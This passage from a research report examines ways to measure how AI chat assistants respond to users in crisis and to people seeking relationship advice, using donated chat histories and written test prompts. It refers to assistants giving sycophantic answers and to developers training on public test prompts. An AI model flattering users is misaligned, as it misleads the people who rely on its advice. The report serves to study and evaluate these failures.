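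The result is weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem. Most of the conversations in that group were about general health, where a referral is often unnecessary. The labels came from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers describe them as unvalidated. The histories also go back well before the questionnaire, so some people may have been fine when they had those conversations. Still, the design is sound, and with better labels it could test whether an assistant responds to need.

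The same study gives reason not to try to identify such people from their language alone. The best classifier caught 49% of those with moderate or worse symptoms, but only 34% of the people it flagged had them, compared with 25% of donors picked at random.

A similar project could use clinics or crisis services to recruit 300 people who had talked to ChatGPT while suicidal. That might be enough people to measure a large change in ChatGPT's replies, if their chat histories covered both the old and the new model. The project would not show how common such conversations are, because it would recruit only people who had had them. It would also miss everyone who had died, and people who felt ChatGPT had treated them badly might be more willing to take part.

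Of the safeguards that companies have described, Anthropic's work on relationship advice would be the easiest to test with donated conversations. About 0.7% of Claude conversations ask for guidance about relationships. To detect a fall in sycophancy from 25% to 12.5%, researchers would need roughly 150 such conversations with each model, drawn from about 21,000 conversations of all kinds. Around 360 people as active as the donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* would produce that many in three months, though the study would need somewhat more people because one person's conversations resemble each other. The study could show whether users got less sycophantic answers, but not that Anthropic's training data caused the change. None of these donation studies has tried this. Nearly all of them collected only ChatGPT histories, although the tool built by Cheng and colleagues also accepts exports from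 Claude.

### Testing the model directly

To study a rare crisis, it is much easier to write the user's messages and send them to the model than to collect real conversations. Collecting five hundred real conversations about suicide in a week would require hundreds of thousands of people to donate their chats. If the prompts and grading rules are public, anyone can repeat a test that uses written messages and run it on several companies' models.

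Anthropic has launched a $5 million programme to fund independent tests of how AI affects users' well-being. Grantees will publish their tests as open-source projects. Anthropic asks them to state what counts as a pass, involve clinicians, check automated graders against experts, and use long conversations in which the risk emerges gradually. It also asks for tests that catch excessive caution as well as harm. For example, diet and exercise advice may be fine for most people who want to lose weight but dangerous for someone with a history of disordered eating. These requirements are sensible, but Anthropic still has some influence over which tests exist because it pays for them and provides the access.

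Researchers can use public prompts to test how a model replies, but not to measure how common a type of conversation is. Like OpenAI's offline evaluations, these prompts also don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, so multiplying its failure rate on them by OpenAI's 0.15% wouldn't give the share of users who get a bad reply. Researchers could make the prompts more realistic by basing them on patterns in donated conversation histories, as Anthropic did with patterns in its own users' pushback.

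Outsiders usually test a model through its API, where it may behave differently than it does in the product. Claude.ai adds its own system prompt, and ChatGPT has sent some sensitive conversations to a different model and can carry notes about risk from one chat to the next. A test through the API could find failures that ChatGPT's users never see, or miss failures that they do see. Testers can check for this by repeating part of the work by hand in the app.

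Developers can also train on public prompts, deliberately or by accident, so a good test needs some prompts that stay private until after the model's release. Since companies retire old models, testers should save every reply. If someone later disputes the grading, clinicians can grade the old and new replies again, side by side, without knowing which model wrote them.
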